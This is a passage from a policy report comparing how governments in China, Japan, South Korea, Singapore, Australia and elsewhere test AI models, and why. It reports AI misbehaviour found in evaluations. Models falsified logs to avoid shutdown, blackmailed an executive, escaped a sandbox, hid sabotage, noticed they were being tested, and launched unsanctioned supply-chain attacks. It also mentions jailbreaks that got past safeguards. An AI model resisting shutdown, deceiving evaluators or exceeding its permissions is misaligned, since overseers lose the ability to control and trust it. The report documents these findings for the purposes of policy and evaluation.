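| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying with limited resources |

The seventh area, collusion between AI systems, is also missing from version 1.5. The omission of biology and chemistry is more serious. In 2025 the researchers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for these risks, and wrote that they would need detailed threat models and deeper tests to say more. Seven months later they updated the areas that a laboratory can test with software alone, but not biology and chemistry. They may have further results that they consider too sensitive to publish, as UK AISI may.

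To test cyber offence, the laboratory worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks. They thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, so they used networks of several machines, did not tell the model which ones were vulnerable, and required it to combine weaknesses. Some targets also had real defences, such as firewalls that filter web traffic.

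In PACEbench, seven leading models solved some of the simple tasks with a single weakness but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past the firewalls. PACEbench concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, because by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network, in every run. PACEbench's design is still useful because it includes firewalls, while "The Last Ones", the UK's older 32-step attack, has no active defences.

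The laboratory also tests agents for unsafe behaviour. Its AgentDoG system monitors an agent's actions and identifies where the danger came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. Alongside it, the researchers published ATBench, a set of 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools.

Several universities have done similar work on propensity. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the company China Mobile put ten frontier models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, and some falsified logs to avoid being shut down. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built an automated system for creating such tests and found that weaker agents mostly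 caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. Chinese researchers do study loss of control, even though the mandatory content test leaves it out.

### CAICT's ranking and its tests of coding models

CAICT helps write national AI standards and runs its own tests. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety with a method for deciding which risks the government should deal with first. The method combines how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

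Risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems get the highest priority. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. CAICT gave loss of control of human-level AI medium-to-low priority because it judged the technology immature and the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

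The method favours risks that someone has already demonstrated, much as Howard Lutnick's mandate for CAISI did. Its weakness is that a risk can score low on likelihood because few people have tested for it. The ranking also came ten months before TC260 listed models that had resisted shutdown and deceived evaluators, so CAICT might rank loss of control higher today.

CAICT's tests followed its priorities. Alongside the report, it released full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The tests covered both ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as requests for malware. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

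The models did worst when testers described a program in words and asked them to write it. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced methods to attack the safeguards, the models refused fewer than 40% of requests. When testers gave them existing code to rewrite for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases. CAISI later found similarly weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Chinese and American testers agree on this problem.

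These figures measure how often a model will produce attack code for a beginner, which reflects its safeguards more than the limits of its capability. They do not show whether the model could carry out a long attack on a company. CAICT published no comparable results for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the report did not discuss those risks. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance.

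CAICT has since moved on to agents. In the second quarter of 2026 it tested a group of them and found that the content they produced was mostly under control, apart from some invented facts. But the agents had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according to the newsletter ChinAI. One would expect this if Chinese developers have spent years preparing for a content test and much less time on what a model does when it can act. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), published that January, CAICT acknowledged that AI is harder to test than older kinds of software and that defences are still exploratory.

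### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI publishes results on catastrophic risks more regularly than any other Chinese organization. It has input into official work through its membership in the new AI safety working group that TC260 set up, but it is not a government body and its results do not bind the regulator.

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. The first edition assessed models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia set it up because companies' own assessments follow no common standard and one-off outside tests cannot show change over time.

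The platform gives each model a risk index in each field, based on both what the model can do and how safely it behaves. An index can therefore rise because a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same. In the first edition, the indices had risen sharply over a year in all four fields.

By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, and in August AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A severalfold rise in an index does not mean that a disaster is several times as likely, and some of the change could come from new methods in version 2.0. The upward direction is consistent with what UK AISI found in cyber offence over the same period.

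The independent monitor is especially useful for biology and chemistry, because the state's Shanghai laboratory has not updated its public results in those fields and CAICT, also a state evaluator, has not published any.

### Who could act as the national evaluator?

China has no single body like UK AISI. The powers and skills that a national evaluator would need are spread over several institutions.

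The CAC has the most power because it runs the registration system for public services and can keep a service off the market. It also has a technical support centre, but its experience is mainly in content and data security. To add a test of biological or cyber capability, it would need outside experts, many of whom work for other ministries or the military.

TC260 could write the test for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 it published a 90-page report on AI agents that describes 11 threats, most of them practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It proposed eight new standards, including one on security testing for agents, and six of the eight are due within one or two years. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing into new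 binding laws. If so, the first official requirement for a dangerous-capability test is more likely to appear in a technical standard than in a statute.

The industry ministry already has a tester in CAICT, which has published results for many models. But CAICT also supports the industry it tests, and the ministry competes with the CAC for influence over AI policy.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese body that foreign governments are most likely to meet. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the February 2025 AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to AI Safety in China (2025). It is a network of existing organisations rather than a new laboratory, so its members have the testing skills. It has no legal right to see a company's model.

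*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of CnAISDA as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but also notes substantial challenges at home and growing tensions abroad. CnAISDA doesn't yet give China a national testing programme, but it does give other countries an organisation to talk to, which is useful now that China and the US have begun a dialogue on AI.

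A law could settle who is in charge, but lawmakers do not seem to be in a hurry. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed comprehensive AI laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk systems. But in April 2026, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for a single AI law.

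### Is China converging with Western testing?

Chinese research looks increasingly similar to research in the EU, Britain and the US. The Shanghai laboratory's seven areas cover most of the EU's four specified risks, and Concordia's first four fields would fit easily in a British or American report. TC260 describes models that hide their abilities, the same problem that led UK AISI to search its test records for sandbagging. Chinese developers have also begun to act on cyber risk. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33% (The Next Web, October 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

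Official testing has changed much less. CAICT observed in 2025 that foreign and Chinese evaluations use similar methods but test different things. It said foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. China's binding test fits that description, and the agencies behind it have published no regular capability scores comparable to UK AISI's.

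China already has a regulator that can require a test, set a pass mark and refuse a service permission to launch, so it is not behind in every respect. American federal law does not require tests of dangerous capabilities either, and UK AISI cannot stop a release. The Chinese regulator could add questions on weapons or attack code to the content test fairly quickly. A serious capability evaluation would be harder to add because it needs access, computing power and a threshold. The current test would also miss a model that a company publishes for download but does not offer as a service in China, and many of China's most capable models are open-weight.

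## What do Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other countries test?

Outside the US, the UK, the EU and China, government evaluators mostly test how AI behaves in local languages, industries and public services. They have published few scores for dangerous capabilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) departed from this pattern in 2026 by testing how well AI models can write attack code. South Korea has gone further by passing binding safety duties for the largest models into law, but its institute had only six technical evaluators in September 2026.

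### Japan's evaluation guides

The Japanese government set up J-AISI in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. J-AISI works with developers by agreement and has signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains that J-AISI is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals.

For its first two years, J-AISI mainly wrote guidance for companies. Its guide to evaluating AI safety has ten "perspectives" for systems that use language models, ranging from harmful output to data quality. In July 2026, J-AISI added two more for agents, after collecting over 200 risk descriptions from 34 publications. J-AISI expects developers and suppliers to do most of the testing and treats outside experts as useful but optional, according to its summary of the new version, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版)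 概要* (2026).

The table matches some of the guide's perspectives with the dangers they come closest to.

| Perspective | Nearest danger | What a company should check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | CBRN weapons, other crime | Whether the system holds back information about terrorism or crime |
| False output and steering | Harmful manipulation | Whether the system steers users' decisions |
| Security | Cyber offence | Whether it refuses to write or run code that could do harm |
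| Agents' autonomous behaviour | Loss of control | Whether people can observe and control risky actions, such as deleting files or gaining permissions |
| Agents' contact with outside systems | Cyber offence, loss of control | Whether the agent sends harmful requests or leaks information |

These checks concern safeguards and behaviour, not how much harm the underlying model could help someone do.

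J-AISI has also released free software that turns its guides into test questions. It is now building a set of Japanese benchmarks called JAI-Trust with companies and research institutes. Eight working groups cover bias, harmful conversations, false information, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks, data leaks, agents and security. Separately, a state research institute and two companies plan a platform that keeps testing models with new borderline questions and hope to run it from the next fiscal year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026).

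### J-AISI's first cyber test

The Japanese government did not think guides were enough. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, concluded that J-AISI had too few people and too little money to evaluate models itself. J-AISI had not checked any models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's views. It had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

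J-AISI's funding is growing faster than its staff. The next supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about $59 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan and nearly four times CAISI's funding for 2026. But this money also has to pay for research on robot safety, and a supplementary budget does not guarantee the same amount every year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants J-AISI to grow to 200 people, like its British counterpart, while the Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for 60 within a year and 100 within three. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI wrote that limits on civil servants' pay made it hard to hire experts.

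The priorities changed too. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from July, sorts AI risks into three types:

- technical risks, such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large failure
- social risks, such as lost jobs and unclear responsibility
- national security risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks.

Under the plan, J-AISI is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security and assess their cyber capabilities. The plan also covers CBRN terrorism, but as a threat for the police and ministries to respond to. The April roadmap, which runs to fiscal 2028, includes tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons.

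The cyber tests came first, and by October 2026 J-AISI had measured how well models develop attack code on a 16-point scale. Akinai (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI called the ability of open-weight models "limited".

GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% of the maximum on J-AISI's test. It earned 21% on CAISI's ExploitBench, which also awards credit at 16 stages. If J-AISI used the same benchmark or a similar one, the two results agree fairly closely. "Limited" would not describe the strongest closed models, since Claude Mythos Preview did far better on ExploitBench.

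### Japan and the G7

Japan's main contribution to international rules is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in 2023 as president of the G7 group of large democracies. G7 leaders agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a system for developers to report how they follow the code. An associated "Friends Group" has grown to 56 countries and regions, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* (2026).

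The process gives other governments a common format for comparing what companies say about their own testing. It involves no government tests and, unlike the EU's AI Act, carries no fines. But small countries can join without employing any evaluators, which helps explain why so many have.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. The main criterion is training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is the same threshold as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government advice for exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria.

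Under Article 32, developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to manage them. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts would also require them to submit the results to the government. Articles 33 to 35 set separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which is AI used in sensitive areas such as health care. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both sets of duties.

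South Korea is the first country with legal safety requirements for frontier AI, according to *The Korea Herald* (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), though this does not count the EU, whose duties had applied since August 2025. The Korean duties are less specific than the EU's. Summaries of the Act describe risk in general terms and mention no list like the EU's four specified risks, so developers may have more freedom to choose which dangers to test for.

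A small model trained for one dangerous purpose could also fall below the compute threshold, and the criterion about fundamental rights further limits which models the law covers.

The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company to correct a problem or suspend a service, and can fine it for ignoring the order. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea need a representative there for the ministry to deal with. For at least the Act's first year, though, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining companies except after serious harm, such as deaths. There has therefore been little chance to see whether the Act changes what companies test.

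### The Korean institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and the Act now gives it a legal basis, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. The institute's staffing became a political issue in September 2026, when a member of the parliamentary science committee disclosed that it had six technical evaluators (Kim, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). Six people could check whether a developer's report makes sense but could not repeat many of its tests.

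The institute kept its model evaluations private for its first year and a half. In June 2026 it decided to release results gradually for Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones, ZDNet Korea reported. One of its specialities is multimodal red-teaming, which means attacking a model through images or sound as well as text. These attacks can reveal gaps that ordinary safeguard tests would not find, because a text filter can miss a forbidden request inside a picture. The institute presented this work to J-AISI in October, at the first technical workshop between the two institutes.

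The institute also has a diplomatic ambition. If the US and China cannot inspect each other's AI systems, a third country or an international body could do it, and South Korea would like that role (Kim, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). It has good relations with Washington and long experience of dealing with Beijing. But both governments would have to trust its results on weapons and hacking, and earning that trust would require far more than six evaluators.

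At home, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, stresses a more ordinary need. In an interview before the institute's second anniversary, he said that people need somewhere to turn when AI causes them new problems (Kim, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). A public help service and a laboratory that tests frontier models need different staff, and the institute can hardly afford to hire both.

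### Singapore's tests of products and languages

Singapore tests deployed AI products more systematically than any of the larger powers. Its government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. The institute does research and cannot require developers to hand over models. Much of the practical testing happens through the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's technology regulator founded in 2023. The foundation's Project Moonshot is a free tool for evaluating language models, and J-AISI consulted it when writing its own guide.

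In 2025 the foundation and the regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested the whole application, including the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and the filters around it. This can give very different results from testing the model alone. For example, a hospital's application could leave a patient's allergy out of a summary because it searched the wrong record, even if the model does well on medical exams.

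In the pilot, testers had to work out the important risks again for each product and struggled to get realistic test data. A fixed question set is therefore of limited use, and testers can learn little about one product from another's results. This makes it hard for Singapore to produce the kind of trend line that UK AISI publishes.

Singapore's other speciality is language. In its first AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. J-AISI brought Japanese security companies to the challenge in January 2026. Singapore also helped lead the Network's joint tests of models in several languages, and the part of a later exercise on data leaks and fraud by AI agents.

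Most of these tests cover harms people are likely to encounter at work or online. Fraud is the clearest overlap with the concerns of British and American evaluators. A company's product could pass every test of this kind even if its underlying model can break into a network.

### Australia's wide remit

Australia's institute began work in 2026 with a much broader set of risks. The technology blog hey.paris quoted its job advertisements, which listed CBRN misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control, "information integrity and influence risks", and wider systemic risks. The first four closely match the four in the EU's Code of Practice, but Australia has neither the EU's legal powers nor an established testing programme like the UK's.

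Australia's AI Safety Institute describes its job as testing new models, helping regulators and influencing international governance. It is part of the industry department and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Its description of its work includes no budget and no power to demand a model, but it has agreements with frontier AI companies.

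Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said the institute had started testing models by mid-2026. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* reported no scores from these tests. Charlton's examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a model that blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, came from other organisations' experiments. He also announced two research projects, one with the Gradient Institute on AI agents and one with CSIRO on how people can oversee AI models. Both relate to loss of control, so Australia has put at least some of its early effort into a risk for which the American centre has no named team.

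Australia has so far relied on British testing for cyber offence. In April 2026, ASD based its advice to Australian organisations partly on UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos (ASD, 2026). Using that test was quicker than building its own, and the danger was much the same in both countries.

The institute's legal position may soon change. The government had dropped plans for mandatory guardrails in favour of updating existing laws, but in November 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that it was preparing to make risk assessments and incident reports compulsory. If that happens, the institute would need to be able to judge the assessments and reports that companies submit.

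### Canada, France, India and Kenya

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years from that year's federal budget. The institute is part of the industry department and has no regulatory powers. Much of its work is research. In July 2025 it joined UK AISI in launching the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion, by the Cabinet Office's figure, for research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. The fund supports research on preventing loss of control rather than testing for it.

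France has a mandate and experienced testers, but it has worked mainly through advice and joint tests rather than publishing its own evaluation suite. INESIA, which the government created in January 2025, coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the state measurement laboratory. Its remit includes risks to national security and support for regulation. It cannot fine developers of general-purpose models because that power belongs to the European Commission. The Commission is also already paying for tests of the EU's four specified risks, so France has less reason than Japan to build a complete suite.

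India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners, rather than a central laboratory with its own suite of dangerous-capability tests. The institute has a research mandate that emphasizes India's languages and social conditions, and it has no power to compel tests. India is not a member of the Network, although the Network met there in February 2026 during the AI Impact Summit.

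Kenya is the Network's only African member. It took part in the multilingual tests alongside Canada, France and South Korea, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Without joint tests like these, evaluators in richer countries would have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

### Should small evaluators copy or specialise?

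Language is the first reason to specialise. Safeguards that work in English may fail in another language, just as Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers changed with the language of the question. Larger institutes cannot solve this just by using AI to mark translated questions, because someone who speaks the language and knows the country has to check the answers. UK AISI reported that in one joint exercise, AI graders disagreed with human graders in roughly 23% to 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

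Limited staff time is another reason for small teams to focus on local tests. Even UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, which soon stopped being useful. A team of six building something similar would have no time for other work, and it would be measuring the same capability as UK AISI. Nobody else is likely to test a Korean public service or how a model handles Aboriginal names.

But a government that only tests language and local products depends on other countries to test for the most severe risks. Cyberattacks and pathogens cross borders, and the few countries that test for them may stop publishing or lose access to models, as UK AISI briefly did in autumn 2026. A government also needs people who have run frontier tests themselves if it wants to judge someone else's results or the reports that developers submit under a law like South Korea's.

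Cyber tests of open-weight models are the easiest to copy because they need neither a developer's permission nor much money for computing. J-AISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows that an institute of modest size can run one. Laboratory studies in biology are much harder to copy.

Most small evaluators would do better to specialise, while keeping a few people who can rerun cyber tests on open-weight models. They can also use their knowledge of local languages when testing for dangerous capabilities, for example by checking whether a model refuses to help with a weapon or an attack when someone asks in Korean, Tamil or Swahili. This would need fluent speakers and weapons experts to work together, and a larger institute could provide the experts.

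## Do stated priorities really decide what gets tested?

Stated priorities decide part of what governments test. They matter most when a government gives one body a specific task, as the White House did in July 2025 when it told CAISI to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. When the priority is general, such as biosecurity, the choice of tests depends more on which tests are easy to score, which models the body can access, what its staff know, and what has recently alarmed ministers. The public record is too thin to rank these influences, partly because governments keep some tests secret.

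### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities | Tests change soon after a mandate changes, and governments with different priorities run different tests |
| Ease of measurement | Governments with different priorities test the same few fields, mostly ones a computer can score |
| Access | Bodies test whichever models they can get, and stop when they lose access |
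| Staff and contractors | A body keeps testing the same fields after its mandate changes, until its people change |
| Recent incidents | New tests appear soon after an alarming event, and in the same field |

The explanations overlap. A government that worries about pathogens hires biologists, so the tests they write are partly a result of that priority. Cyber and CBRN capabilities are also only relatively easy to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, points out that even these capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, as do loss of control and self-improving AI.

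The most useful cases are bodies whose mandate changed and whose earlier tests are public. The American and British institutes both changed their names in 2025, a few months after jointly testing two models.

### The joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, compared the new models with earlier ones, and gave the companies its findings before launch. Both used question sets, agent tasks and experts who watched the models work.

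US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers all of these except safeguards. The table gives the main scores, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
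| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In the machine-learning test, 100% means the largest improvement that people had achieved.

US AISI tested biology with multiple-choice questions about research tasks. Claude scored well below human experts on most of them, but sometimes beat the experts when it had bioinformatics software. The software also helped o1, especially with questions on DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings on either model. Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, and US AISI did so with jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

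US AISI borrowed much of its expertise for the o1 test. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent cyber specialists, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security sent biologists.

The scores are a poor baseline, so it is safer to compare which fields the institutes tested. UK AISI compared o1 with the same four models it had tested a month earlier, yet the best apprentice-level cyber score among those four rose from 36% to 46%. The models had not changed, so the increase must have come from the testing method or from chance.

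### Before and after the new mandates

| Field | US since June 2025 | UK since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Grew | Grew |
| Biology | Capability scores vanished from public reports; safeguard tests appeared | Survived, with published scores |
| Software | Survived | Survived |
| AI development | Vanished from public reports | Survived |
| Safeguards | Survived, with agent hijacking added | Grew |
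| Chinese political narratives | New in 2025, absent from 2026 reports | None |
| Persuasion and social effects | None | Grew |

The test of political narratives is the best evidence that priorities matter. CAISI published its first results about two months after the AI Action Plan, and NIST presented the evaluation as a response to the plan. The 2024 joint tests included no similar test. But the plan followed a surge in the use of DeepSeek's models, whose downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Alarm about DeepSeek could have caused both the plan's instruction and the test. The test later disappeared from CAISI's reports, which suggests that an instruction can start a test without keeping it going.

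Biology is harder to explain. It is in Lutnick's mandate but has no published capability scores. Lack of access isn't the reason, because CAISI was able to test GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities. Difficulty isn't a good explanation either, since in 2024 US AISI had biology questions that a computer could mark.

CAISI has also been buying and hiring expertise in the field. Signature Science (2025), an American contractor, announced that CAISI had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks under an agreement worth up to $3 million. NIST advertised a job running national security evaluations of specialised biological models. OpenAI has described working with CAISI and UK AISI to attack its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI most likely still tests models' biological capabilities and keeps the results private, as UK AISI did in 2024.

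The loss of the AI development test fits the mandate better. In 2024 US AISI measured whether an agent could improve a machine-learning model, one sign that AI might speed up its own development. None of the capability benchmarks in CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 measures this, and Lutnick's mandate omits the risk. But CAISI's recent public reports mostly cover Chinese models that are less capable than the leading American ones, and such a test would be less urgent for them.

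The July 2026 joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the closest match to the 2024 tests because the same two institutes worked together again, but this time they tested only cyber capabilities. They published a week after Kimi K3's release, and NIST explained that the way the model was hosted restricted which cyber tests they could run. The short timeline and limited access may therefore have narrowed the assessment as much as the American mandate did.

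In Britain, the name change altered UK AISI's tests very little. Around that time, its website listed work on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, safeguards, and how society could withstand AI risks. It has since published work on all of these. This continuity could mean that staff and existing tests determine what a body does next, but it could also mean that priorities do, because ministers said the institute's priorities had hardly changed.

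Crime is better evidence on this question because it was a new emphasis in 2025. So far it has led to few public tests. The contrast with CAISI's political test suggests that specific instructions lead to tests faster than broad ones.

### Claude Mythos and the official response

Claude Mythos Preview shows what an alarming event can change. The main steps took eight weeks:

- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic published its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) and limited access to selected organisations that would use the model for defence.
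- **Within a week:** UK AISI published its own tests. CEPA, a think tank, reported that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety.
- **In the days after the announcement:** The White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. According to IFP, a research group in Washington, CISA still had no access weeks later.
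- **5 May:** CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **21 May:** President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).
- **2 June:** He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which created the classified cyber test.

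The British results gave officials good reason to worry. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that by mid-May a newer version had completed that one too, in three of ten attempts.

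Sceptics doubted that Mythos was such a large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. If they are right, officials may have reacted partly to Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back.

Cyber offence was already an American priority before Mythos. Lutnick had named it ten months earlier, and US AISI had tested for it in 2024. The urgency, the agencies in charge and the plan for an official threshold changed after Mythos. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the Treasury's leading role reflects concern about attacks on banks. So the incident explains the timing and form of the new test better than it explains the choice of field.

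### Was the response too narrow?

According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, NIST said in May that testing before release would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the classified process in the June order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities".

In Rosen and O'Brien's collection *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the order's focus on cyber understandable. But he wants its threshold to also cover CBRN weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, and warns that otherwise the government might not see other dangers until they have arrived. O'Brien says the NSA should also consider models that companies never plan to release, because companies use their most capable models internally first.

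*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) goes further and argues that policymakers misread the event. The cyber results raised the question of what a criminal could ask the model to do, but earlier versions had also acted against instructions. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. Anthropic also found that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested.

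UK AISI also tested Mythos for sabotage. The model did not start sabotaging work on its own, but when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually hid what it was doing. Anthropic said nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and the final model was much better, although reckless behaviour had not disappeared completely.

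The criticism holds for the order but is weaker for the American response as a whole, because CAISI's voluntary agreements still allow tests of biological and chemical risks. Britain studied both hacking and sabotage in the same model within three weeks of the model's announcement, so the announcement itself did not make a narrow response necessary.

### Incidents that were not about misuse

Two later incidents help separate the effect of incidents on testing from the effect of mandates. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face the first publicly known case of its kind. If incidents alone drove testing, the US should have responded with public tests for loss of control. CAISSI published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, but its September list of teams still included none for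 loss of control.

In August, UK AISI disclosed an incident caused by its own agents. Less than eight weeks later, it published a new evaluation of whether models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, the kind AISI says Mythos 5 pursued in the incident. The institute already had loss of control in its remit and staff who tested for it. It also had an interest in understanding its own accident, so the comparison between the two cases is imperfect. But they suggest that an incident leads to a test more readily when a body already has the mandate and the staff.

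### Three mismatches

Whether a test matches a government's priorities can depend on which document one reads. Through a tender, the European Commission is paying for work on sociotechnical risks such as discrimination, which are not among the four risks that its Code of Practice specifies. But the AI Act, which ranks above the Code, names fundamental rights and harm to society, so the tender may follow the Act more closely than the Code does.

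Stated priorities and actual testing differ more clearly in China. CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low in November 2025, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for deception and self-replication before and after the ranking. CAICT's ranking did not bind the laboratory, and TC260's national framework had mentioned loss of control since 2024, so the laboratory was not defying official priorities. Its own research interests seem to have influenced its choice of tests more than the ranking did. The tests were probably also chosen because they need only software, which makes them easier to run.

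The third case is Britain's research on persuasion, which continued after the institute's remit moved towards security. AISI's website lists one article on human influence from before the institute changed its name and four from after. The large persuasion study of December 2025 may have been under way before the change, but it is unlikely that all the later work was. In April 2026 the institute published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and RealityTest came out in June.

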